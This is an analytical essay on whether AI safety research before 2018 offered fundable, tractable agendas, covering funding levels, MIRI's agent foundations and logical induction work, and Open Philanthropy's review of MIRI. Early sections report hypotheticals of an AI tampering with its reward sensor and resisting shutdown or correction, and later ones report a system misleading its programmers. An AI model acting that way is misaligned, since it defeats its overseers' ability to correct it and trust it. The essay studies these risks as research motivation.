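# Whether tractable AI safety research agendas existed before 2018

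## What does it mean to say that there was nothing good to fund?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A handful of people took it up in the 2000s, and by 2015 some prominent computer scientists and entrepreneurs were also calling it important. Yet before 2018, philanthropists worldwide spent only a few million dollars a year on it. One defence of that record is that there was nothing good to fund, meaning that the field had no research agendas on which money could have bought progress. A research agenda here is a stated set of problems, with reasons why solving them matters and methods for starting on them.

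### The worry, and the technology behind it

Holden Karnofsky was the executive director of Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder in this period. In May 2016 his *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave lay readers an example of the problem. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to obtain a high numerical reward. DeepMind had used it to build a system that played many Atari games very well, with the game score as its reward. A far more capable system that could act outside a video game could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that reports the reward, and then keeping people from switching the system off or fixing the sensor. This would formally be a correct solution to the task its designers set, but not the one they wanted. Tests might not reveal the problem, since the behaviour might appear only once the system was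 sophisticated enough, and had enough information about the world, to find the strategy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made the most detailed case for worrying about such systems in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an August 2015 report that shares its title with Karnofsky's later post, describes one of his scenarios, in which a factory AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, had similar concerns. Both men feared that a very intelligent machine would very competently pursue exactly the flawed goal its makers had given it, not that it would misunderstand them.

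In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit, held a conference on AI safety. An open letter calling for research followed, and many machine learning researchers signed it. That July, Fortune (2015) named Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among those worried about AI.

The AI systems of the time were impressive but narrow. Deep learning, which fits very complex models to large amounts of data, had produced most of the recent gains. Karnofsky (2016) described these gains in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. The error rate for transcribing one standard set of telephone conversations fell from about 24% to about 8% between 2011 and 2015. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat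 Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, four games to one.

These methods had many limitations. Researchers had trouble combining them with symbolic and logical reasoning. On newer tasks, such as describing a picture in a sentence, they seldom matched people. Many of the best systems also performed poorly when conditions differed from those in training. Nobody had a general-purpose language model yet; *Timeline of AI safety* dates GPT-2 to 2019 and GPT-3 to 2020. An alignment researcher in 2016 could run experiments on game-playing systems and image classifiers, but could not give a broadly capable system instructions in plain English and watch how it responded.

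Nobody knew how long all this would take. Karnofsky thought there was a 10% or greater chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. He also thought it quite plausible that it was more than a century away.

### Who did the work, and what it cost

The oldest research group was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded in 2000 under another name. It turned towards mathematical research in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Bostrom worked, was founded in 2005 and dealt mostly with strategy. DeepMind (founded in 2010 and bought by Google in 2014) and OpenAI (a non-profit laboratory announced in December 2015) were AI developers that employed a few safety researchers. Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible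 AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. FLI mattered mainly because it passed money to researchers. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for a grant competition. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, these were the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety.

*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* explains that Open Philanthropy was a joint project of Good Ventures (the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna) and GiveWell (a non-profit that evaluates causes for donors). Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving.

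The usual figures for AI safety spending come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (February 2017): $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015, $6.56 million for 2016 and a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. All of the 2014 money went to MIRI and the Oxford institute. At the end of 2016, MIRI was still the largest research group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. According to Karnofsky, Google bought DeepMind for $500 million. The field's entire spending in 2016 was a little over 1% of that.

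These totals cover organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and they count money when it was spent, which may be a year or more after a donor announced it. They leave out computer scientists who worked on verifying, auditing or explaining AI systems for other reasons, though some of that work may well have been relevant. But they include strategy, ethics, outreach and rationality training, so only part of the money went to technical alignment research. The industry figures are rough guesses that assume $300,000 per researcher. This makes growth look faster than it was, because a researcher who left a non-profit for OpenAI could add about ten times as much to the total while doing the same work.

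The 2017 forecast, described in the original as "a very loose guess", is the weakest of the four. It came out a month before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. That grant was for general support, so its size doesn't show how much went to alignment research. Even with these corrections, the field was very small and growing fast from almost nothing.

### The defence as people made it at the time

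Open Philanthropy's own writings contain the most careful versions of this claim. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy called research on AI risk promising but the field "relatively thin", and was unsure what would be left to fund after Musk's $10 million. That August, it also worried that early efforts might turn out redundant or inefficient, because the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away and other people might do the most important work later, when the dangers were closer and easier to understand.

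Open Philanthropy had raised the priority of AI risk by September 2015, after making a grant of about $1.2 million to FLI. In a May 2016 post, Karnofsky made it a major priority for the year, but wrote that "we aren't sure we'll identify very large funding opportunities this year". He saw little that was "shovel-ready", meaning grants his staff could investigate and recommend quickly. Senior staff time was scarcer for him than money.

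Other premises in the same post strengthen the case. The people Karnofsky most wanted to see working on these risks were leading machine learning researchers, who had little professional incentive to do so. Promoting particular lines of research without their support could backfire, because other scientists might take the subject less seriously. If these premises are right, then even if the field had plenty of ideas, it was short of people who could do the research and people who could judge it, and more money would not have produced either quickly. A funder who waited a year or two would still have the money and would have better grants to choose from.

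Some individual donors reasoned along similar lines. Gaensbauer (2016), in *Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain*, quotes one of them, Topher Hallquist, who thought that after Musk's gift there was a strong case for waiting to see what the new money achieved. Gaensbauer disagreed that the field was full, and guessed that it could have used $10 million to $25 million productively in 2016, or roughly one and a half to four times what it spent. But he offered no calculation for the range, and he conceded that outsiders could hardly estimate it. A commenter on his post replied that Open Philanthropy had topped up FLI's grant money by the amount it believed worth granting, and would have given more had it seen more good proposals. The comment is decent evidence that Open Philanthropy believed good proposals were scarce, though that belief could have been wrong.

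Nobody held the defence very firmly, at least in its sweeping form. Karnofsky's doubt concerned "very large" grants in a single year, and what counts as large depends on the funder. Open Philanthropy's March 2015 update had said that a substantial commitment to a cause would likely mean $5 million to $30 million a year, when everyone working on AI safety was spending less than $5 million a year in total. A gap of half a million dollars could be a fine opportunity for an ordinary donor but barely worth the staff time for a foundation of this size. In the post where he expressed his doubt, Karnofsky also wrote that some existing organisations had substantial room for more funding, meaning that they could use more money well in a given period, and that a good deal of technical work was worth doing immediately. He concluded from the shortage of ready grants that his senior staff should put more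 time into AI that year than into any other cause.

In September 2016, Karnofsky (2016) put risks from advanced AI first among the three topics in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had originally guessed that the relevant experts had strong reasons for not being concerned and weren't bothering to explain them. Getting to know the machine learning community changed his mind.

The complaint that too few good grants were ready to fund continued after 2018. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, later wrote in a forum comment that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent ones it found. In the same comment, he said that a shortage of grantmakers was holding the programme back. From outside, a funder's shortage of grantmakers looks much like a shortage of good projects.

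### Three claims in one sentence

"There was nothing good to fund" can mean at least three different things:

1. No agenda existed. Nobody had written down problems that a researcher could pick up.
2. Agendas existed, but progress on them was not possible with the tools of the time. In other words, they were not tractable.
3. Progress was possible, but more money would not have bought more of it. The field had little absorptive capacity, the amount it can spend before the value of each extra dollar falls sharply.

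Almost no funder can have believed the first claim after 2015. Open Philanthropy's August 2015 report lists several agendas, though it describes FLI's as "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations". That is a good reason not to count a mere list of topics as an agenda.

The second claim had at least one prominent adherent in Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain. He compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and said he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. Karnofsky had once given weight to a related argument, that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that present work would be irrelevant, but he had largely dropped it by 2016. He reasoned that if there was a real chance of transformative AI within twenty years, present methods might well still matter in that scenario. Conversations about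 open technical problems had also persuaded him that there was work worth doing whatever the date. The third claim is closest to what he and his colleagues wrote.

People often confuse the second and third claims. Imagine an institute with three mathematicians, each of whom costs $200,000 a year and proves one useful theorem a year. A donor offers to raise the budget from $600,000 to $6 million, but only one other person in the world has the right training and is willing to come. The first $200,000 of the new money hires her and buys a fourth theorem, and the remaining $5.2 million buys nothing that year. The second claim is false of this institute, because progress is possible at $200,000 a theorem, but the third is true or very nearly true.

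Suppose the donor now spends $2 million of the idle money on scholarships for twenty doctoral students. There are still only four theorems in each of the next two years. But if half the students turn out well, the institute will have ten more people to hire in five years, and with fourteen mathematicians it can use $2.8 million a year instead of $800,000. This is field-building, spending meant to increase the number of capable researchers whatever the results of the project it pays for. The third claim therefore can't be checked without a time span, because it may be true of a field over one year and false over five. Karnofsky counted fellowships and other "pipeline building" among the things he hoped to fund, and he thought that a growing field might prove valuable even if its first research turned out to be useless.

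### How to test an agenda

Four bodies of work were available by the end of 2017: MIRI's mathematical programme on ideal reasoners, the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the research on assistance games at Russell's centre, and Paul Christiano's work on human feedback and amplification. The same five tests apply to each.

| Test | What would count as passing | What it bears on | Could a funder check it by the end of 2017? |
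|---|---|---|---|
| A clear problem | Two competent researchers would agree on whether someone had solved it | Claim 1 | Yes |
| A way to tell progress | A proof, a benchmark, or an experiment that can fail | Claim 2 | Yes |
| Results by the end of 2017 | Theorems, algorithms or experiments that outside specialists accept | Claim 2 | Mostly, with expert help |
| Use in later systems | People building AI after 2017 took up the methods | Whether the progress mattered | No |
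| Capacity to spend more | Able people, computers or training places that money could have secured | Claim 3 | In part, by asking the researchers |

The fourth test is the most tempting and the easiest to misuse. A company may adopt a method because it makes a product better, but that is little evidence that the method would make a very capable system safe. Theory may also go unused for decades before it matters. When Karnofsky wrote in 2016, he and his advisers were unsure where the limits of deep learning lay, or whether it had any. It would be unfair to blame a funder that year for not foreseeing which methods developers would want for the language models of the 2020s, and too generous to excuse a careless grant because it happened to produce something useful.

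Funders could still know a good deal. Karnofsky's May 2016 post already listed technical problems worth working on. The list includes machines that learn the values of others, reinforcement learners that do not seize control of their own reward, a better theory of what powerful AI systems should be like, and the approach in Christiano's blog posts. It covers all four bodies of work, at least in outline. Three of the researchers who advised him on the technology, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which came out that June, and he added a link to it within days.

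## What did agent foundations try to solve, and how far did it get?

Agent foundations is MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner inside the world should form beliefs and make decisions. It is the oldest of these bodies of work and the furthest from ordinary machine learning. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, set out the problems it aimed to solve. MIRI released this agenda in December 2014 with six supporting papers (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). It added "agent foundations" to the title in 2016 to distinguish the work from a newer agenda on machine learning.

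Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to keep such an agent open to correction while its programmers fix their mistakes. They gave most space to reliability because it offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately. They included only problems they considered tractable, meaning concrete and open to immediate progress. They also wanted problems that few others were working on, that would help with alignment in particular, and that could not safely be left to later AI systems. For example, they thought program verification was crucial but left it out because it already had an active research community.

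### Four puzzles about an ideal reasoner

The agenda's reliability problems fall under four headings: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal way to learn about an unknown world. A predictor receives a stream of bits, considers every computer program that could be producing them, gives simpler programs more weight, and predicts the next bit. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, adds actions and a reward. In both models the reasoner is outside the world and interacts with it only through a channel. A real robot's computer is inside the world, and might be behind a wall the robot is about to drill through. AIXI's possible worlds don't contain the computer running AIXI, so a robot built on this model could not properly represent that drilling might destroy its own computer. Soares and Fallenstein asked what should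 replace Solomonoff's list of possible worlds if every possible world has to contain the reasoner.

Agent foundations researchers saw a related difficulty with goals. Like the system in Karnofsky's example, AIXI could raise its reward by seizing control of the inputs that carry it. Its designers would rather score it on the state of the world, such as how much diamond it contains. But if they define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, and the agent's best model of physics is a quantum model with no list of atoms, they still have to specify which parts of the model count as diamond.

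The puzzle in decision theory comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both betray. Now suppose the players are exact copies of one deterministic program. Neither can affect the other, so standard causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed and recommends betrayal. But identical programs in identical situations make the same move, so the only possible outcomes are mutual silence and mutual betrayal, and silence is better for both. A good theory would account for this logical link, but it is hard to say which opponents it covers. The opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the agent's move only 98% of the time. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues published an encouraging result about programs that read each other's source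 code and decide by what they can prove about each other. These programs can cooperate without letting an opponent exploit them.

Logical uncertainty is the ignorance of someone who has all the facts but has not worked out what follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein's example is a box containing a complicated machine that takes in a ball through one chute and drops it into one of two output chutes. Ordinary probability theory can describe a person who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not one who has the full blueprint and still can't tell where the ball will come out. This is because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real reasoner does.

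Vingean reflection is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict something smarter than oneself. A program that acts only when it can prove an action is safe might consider building a faster program with the same rule. It can't check everything its successor would do, because if it could, the successor would be no smarter. It could try to reason that the successor uses the same axioms, that these axioms are sound, and that whatever the successor proves safe is therefore safe. Results going back to Kurt Gödel in the 1930s block this argument, so the program cannot approve a successor exactly as cautious as itself. A consistent formal system of any real strength cannot prove its own consistency, and it becomes inconsistent if it adopts the general rule that whatever it can prove is true.

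### Why MIRI wanted a theory first

None of these puzzles looks much like an AI accident. MIRI studied them because it believed that designers who lack a theory of what they are building will make mistakes they cannot see. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated this with a genetic algorithm that two engineers used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this solution in a simulation containing only the parts its designers thought relevant. Testing alone can't rule out such surprises in a much more capable system, so Soares and Fallenstein also wanted to understand why a system should behave well outside the tests.

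Soares and Fallenstein hoped to develop a theory of general intelligence that would guide practical work, though they did not expect the theory itself to be a usable program. They took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a move doesn't follow necessarily from the position, as a step in algebra follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can design practical methods that approximate the search.

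Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety research, found this argument hard to pin down even after many conversations with MIRI. His rough summary in 2017 was that past some point, people will not be able to intervene in a sufficiently capable system. On this account, without a satisfying description of how such a system should reason, its designers will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to cause a catastrophe.

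Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, called this a decent summary but changed the last step. He said that many mistakes that look small early in the design make the finished system extremely difficult to align. He compared them to how the designers of the C programming language chose, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. Decades later, that choice was still a major source of security holes. He did not think advanced AI had to be free of bugs or proven safe. If a design had a serious flaw, he thought the system would most likely not work, or might misbehave so plainly that its developers would know not to use it.

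Soares added that MIRI had not chosen its problems to match particular failures. It worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will face it, and because designers will need to understand that reasoning to point the system at the right goal. When Dewey pressed him, Soares named some kinds of failure that worried him. A system might mislead its programmers because their false beliefs help it reach its goal, or its goal might match their wishes only while it is weak. But he expected a better theory to help with many such failures at once, and usually saw no simple relationship between one open problem and one failure.

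People often defend basic science this way, and the position is coherent, but it makes the work hard for an outsider to judge. A funder could not judge a theorem by which accident it would prevent, only by whether the mathematics was good and whether real AI systems would ever resemble what it described.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best evidence for the quality of its mathematics is a result about logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) showed how a reasoner can give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not yet had time to prove or refute. A grant from FLI's 2015 competition helped pay for the work.

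Their example is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit should think this about 10% likely, but the laws of probability don't allow that answer. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is something else, the claim must have a probability of zero.

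Garrabrant and his co-authors treated probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents on day *n* means that the reasoner thinks the sentence is 10% likely to be true and will buy or sell the share at that price. A slow theorem prover outputs more proofs each day. A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

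A trader exploits the market if it can gain without limit while risking only a bounded sum. Formally, the trader's cash and shares have a value on each day *n* under every labelling of sentences as true or false that is consistent (by simple logic) with what the theorem prover has published by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and labellings, have a floor but no ceiling. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader can do so, and a reasoner whose prices satisfy it is a *logical inductor*. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the work, gave the intuition that if a fast program can spot a pattern in mathematics and the prices don't reflect it, some trader can use the pattern to make money.

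The far digits of pi are an example. Suppose that on each day *n* a new share starts trading, which pays $1 if digit number 10ⁿ is a 7. Each day's digit is ten times further out than the last, so efficient traders soon have no time to calculate it, and nobody knows a quick way to guess it. If the price of new shares stays at 20 cents, a trader can sell one, wait for the theorem prover to settle that digit, and then sell another. If about one digit in ten is a 7, as one would expect, the trader collects $20 on every hundred sales and pays out about $10. An unlucky run of sevens may cost it a few dollars, but over time its winnings grow without limit and the market fails the criterion. If the price stays at 5 cents, a different trader wins in the same way by buying. A logical inductor's opening price for each new share therefore has to approach 10 cents. When the theorem prover reaches a digit,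 the price of its share goes to $1 or to zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover, and gave an algorithm for one. The algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and merges them into one big trader that takes in more of them every day. Then it searches for prices that let the big trader make at most a tiny profit. Such prices always exist because the rules require every trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. Without this rule, a sentence like "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because traders would want to buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price.

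Many other properties follow from the criterion, including that prices settle down. If a share kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader that never held more than one share could make at least 20 cents on each swing while risking no more than 40. In the limit, prices also obey the laws of probability. Traders can enforce those laws without understanding the sentences they trade. If shares in a sentence and its negation together cost 80 cents, buying both pays $1 whichever is true. Garrabrant and colleagues listed twelve properties that philosophers and logicians had proposed for a good reasoner. They designed for only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten followed. One of the ten is a kind of self-trust that bears on the puzzle about successors. A logical inductor expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones, and the usual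 paradoxes of self-reference do not arise.

The algorithm's inventors called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It finds patterns by brute force, running through every possible efficient trader. Most of its guarantees concern the long run, so the theorem about pi gives no day by which the prices of far digits will be close to 10 cents. For some guarantees, no computable time limit can exist. The price of every provable sentence eventually approaches $1, but a program that could calculate how long this takes could also determine whether any given sentence is provable, by checking prices against a series of deadlines. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that. Users also can't make the algorithm work on a particular question first, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

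Even so, logical induction was real progress. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had written that it was not yet clear which properties a good set of starting probabilities for mathematical claims should have, or which were possible. Less than two years later, researchers had a precise definition, a proof that it could be met, and a long list of consequences. At least one part of the agenda was therefore tractable with the tools of the time. Soares went further and counted logical induction as serious progress on two of the big open problems, maybe three.

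The puzzle of the two copies stayed open. To choose between moves, a deterministic program has to work out what would happen if it made a move that it will not make. Its making that move is logically impossible. Mathematicians sometimes reason sensibly about impossible things. In 1993, for example, they could have said what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the only answer in strict logic is that everything would follow, including 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues saw some reason to hope that logical inductors would give sensible answers to such questions, but could not guarantee it.

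### A second agenda, mostly undone

Agent foundations researchers made few assumptions about what advanced AI would look like or when it would arrive. In spring 2016, some MIRI researchers began to think they should spend more time on machine learning. That May, MIRI (2016) announced that Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, half of its research team, would spend most of their time on a new agenda for at least a year. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) described eight research areas.

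One area concerns how a system applies its concepts in unusual cases. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) gives the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and has to decide whether the cat is food. The robot could notice that its training doesn't settle the question and ask a person. Or it could have a cautious concept of food that excludes anything unusual, since a cooking robot does less harm by recognising too few foods than too many. Other areas included how to measure a system's side effects, and how to build a system that stops once it has done a task well enough. MIRI meant this agenda to help most if advanced AI came relatively soon and developed fairly directly from the machine learning of the day. Several of its problems overlap with those in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

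MIRI planned to divide its time about equally between the two agendas, but the change was smaller in practice. Taylor, who led the new programme, later stopped working on it. An outside review, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, found that most of MIRI's published work still seemed to be on agent foundations. This did not bother the reviewer, who had thought the turn to machine learning was a mistake because hardly anyone outside MIRI would do the more abstract work. According to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI intended to keep working on agent foundations while looking for software engineers, preferably with machine learning experience, to try out some new ideas in code.

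The eight problems are therefore poor evidence either way about tractability. MIRI wrote them down and hardly tested whether its researchers could solve them.

### What has come of the theory since

Soares had set MIRI the very ambitious target of producing, by 2020, a version of AIXI that is fully part of its own world. Nobody met it, though mathematicians have kept building on the ideas. Logical inductors have beliefs but do not act, and in 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to decisions with a theory in which simple hypotheses compete to recommend an agent's actions. Another MIRI idea from the same period, the reflective oracle, lets ideal agents reason about other agents as powerful as themselves. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor used it to extend a 2016 result about how such agents learn to predict one another.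 The same year Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, many of them at Google, developed a theory of AIXI-like agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict, a problem close to the first puzzle on MIRI's list.

By 2026, people who wanted a deeper theory of AI were also drawing on other mathematics, such as singular learning theory (a geometric account of how models learn) and causal models of what makes something an agent. Supporters of agent foundations count some of this work as agent foundations. Even admirers say it isn't ready to build into AI systems.

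None of the work on MIRI's four puzzles appears to have been applied to the AI systems in use today. Developers build a language model by training a neural network on large amounts of text and then adjusting it with further training, and they didn't need a theory of logical uncertainty to do this.

Soares argued that agent foundations was basic science still in progress, and cited Shannon, Turing and Bayes as precedents. Bayesian probability is seldom practical in its pure form, but it helps machine learning researchers see why some methods work, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. Garrabrant and colleagues compared their work to Solomonoff's ideal predictor. No computer can run it, but its basic recipe of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. They suggested trying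 a small version of their own market, with very simple traders in a narrow field, and wrote that whether it would work was an open empirical question. Defenders also point out that much less effort has gone into finding a theory of this kind than into deep learning. They add that before Newton, physics would have looked too messy to be described by laws as short as his.

Dewey agreed with MIRI that the existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, and he was fairly sure that its decision theory was good philosophy. But he doubted, as did most of the outside experts Open Philanthropy consulted, that the work would help anyone build safe AI. He knew of no case in which a complete formal description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The obvious candidates were AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor. Soares answered that AIXI had little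 influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. But Dewey's worry went beyond AIXI. One might in principle describe a neural network as an approximation to an ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how the network fails. Practical approximations might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Some contributors to agent foundations share his doubts. One mathematician, whose early idea led to the result on cooperating programs, still loves the subject but sees little connection between it and the AI that companies are now building.

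The value of agent foundations depends heavily on whether very capable AI will keep resembling today's neural networks. Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the field rested on the possibility that it won't. The appeal to Newton is weaker than it sounds, because short laws turned up in his subject but not in some others. MIRI's own comparison with chess is fairer, but less favorable to agent foundations. Programmers had chess programs that searched Shannon's tree within about ten years of his paper. Logical induction, published in September 2016, still has no practical version after ten years. General reasoning is a far larger problem than chess, so ten years is too short to call the theory a dead end. But a funder who wanted help with the AI systems of the 2020s would not have got it from this result.

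## Could MIRI have used a much larger budget well?

In 2016, MIRI was spending about $2 million a year. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would spend no more time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. Any further money would go to prizes for open technical questions in AI safety, for which MIRI wanted $5 million. By its own account, then, MIRI could use at most about twice what it was already spending, apart from the prizes.

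The prizes were a way to spend more without hiring anyone. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that MIRI researchers and associates took first or second place in each of the first four rounds of a separate competition, the AI Alignment Prize. This weakly suggests that much of a larger prize fund might have gone to people who were already working on the subject.

### Open Philanthropy's review

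Open Philanthropy considered paying for most of MIRI's growth, but found its work unusually hard to assess. The research did not fit into any one academic field, and few people clearly had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy therefore set up a review of five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered especially noteworthy. All five were on agent foundations. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the fifth with programs that reason about programs like themselves.

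Two of four technical advisors (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up the remaining result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Christiano and Dewey reviewed it, after a presentation. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and what it could do for the safety of advanced AI. Finally, the advisors spent a day discussing their impressions with Dewey, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

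They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. The advisors generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial, though some thought it would help if anyone could do it. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

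The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which showed how a certain kind of theorem-proving program can safely reason about itself. Its outside reviewer thought that few computer scientists could have done the work. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the advisors thought the five results were comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and that such a student would have done substantially more with supervision.

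This was a harsh verdict on an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but the sample was not MIRI's best work. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, because it wanted to know what one more hire would add and to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped write. That selection suited a decision about whether to pay for four more researchers, but it made the sample a poor guide to what MIRI's strongest people could do. Soares later said he and Open Philanthropy had also misunderstood each other. He had sent results he thought important for the research programme, and would have chosen differently if he had been trying to impress outsiders with the mathematics.

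MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had much more time to talk with its researchers. Soares gave one of the papers a 20% chance of seeming good to outside reviewers, and another 8%. If bad reviews were likely either way, they are weak evidence about the research. But the reviewers recognised Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as good, so they could see quality in work of this kind. Dewey also had many conversations with MIRI's staff. One critic told Soares that he could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, and that if MIRI couldn't convince someone like Dewey, it had poor prospects of working with the wider AI community.

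MIRI (2016) publicly called the criticisms in the reviews generally reasonable. It also pointed out that two of the papers the reviewers had disliked led directly to logical induction, which it considered a much more significant result.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who donated to MIRI that winter, agreed with parts of the review but called the comparison with a graduate student "bemusingly unfair". A student in an established field works on problems that others have already made precise, whereas MIRI had to find the problems and state them mathematically. Once someone has done that, the solution may not be technically hard. He knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and thought some of the most talented could plausibly match MIRI's output, but he thought the review's wording implied a much lower standard. He said he would be ecstatic if a bright student, left alone with AI safety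 for one to three years, came back with something like MIRI's work.

Steinhardt replied that the reviewers had examined the theory closely. One outside reviewer had asked why the properties in MIRI's definition were the right ones, and complained that the paper ignored how much computation its method would take. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the review had given real weight to this, but he still thought MIRI might be building something useful and explaining it badly. Open Philanthropy was more inclined to doubt that the work was very useful.

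Logical induction suggests that Cotton-Barratt was at least partly right about progress. It does less to weaken the review's doubts about relevance, because developers of advanced AI might have no use even for a better theorem.

### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy would have given MIRI about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, if it had chosen to let MIRI grow as fast as it could. This would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Instead it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. Its staff thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose $500,000 to show that they saw substantial value in MIRI, without endorsing it so strongly as to meet all its needs.

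Most of their reasons for giving anything had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did. It would probably add to the number of thoughtful safety researchers without taking them from places where they could do more good. MIRI's senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review. And because so few people were qualified to assess the research, the assessment might be wrong.

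Open Philanthropy also described MIRI as relatively "shovel-ready", with room for more funding. Karnofsky had complained in May that he saw few grants of this kind, but his organisation turned down most of this one because it doubted the research. It also feared side effects. MIRI's staff could be undiplomatic, and Open Philanthropy believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem or afraid of being associated with it. Open Philanthropy had also made few grants in the field at the time, so a large one to MIRI could have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

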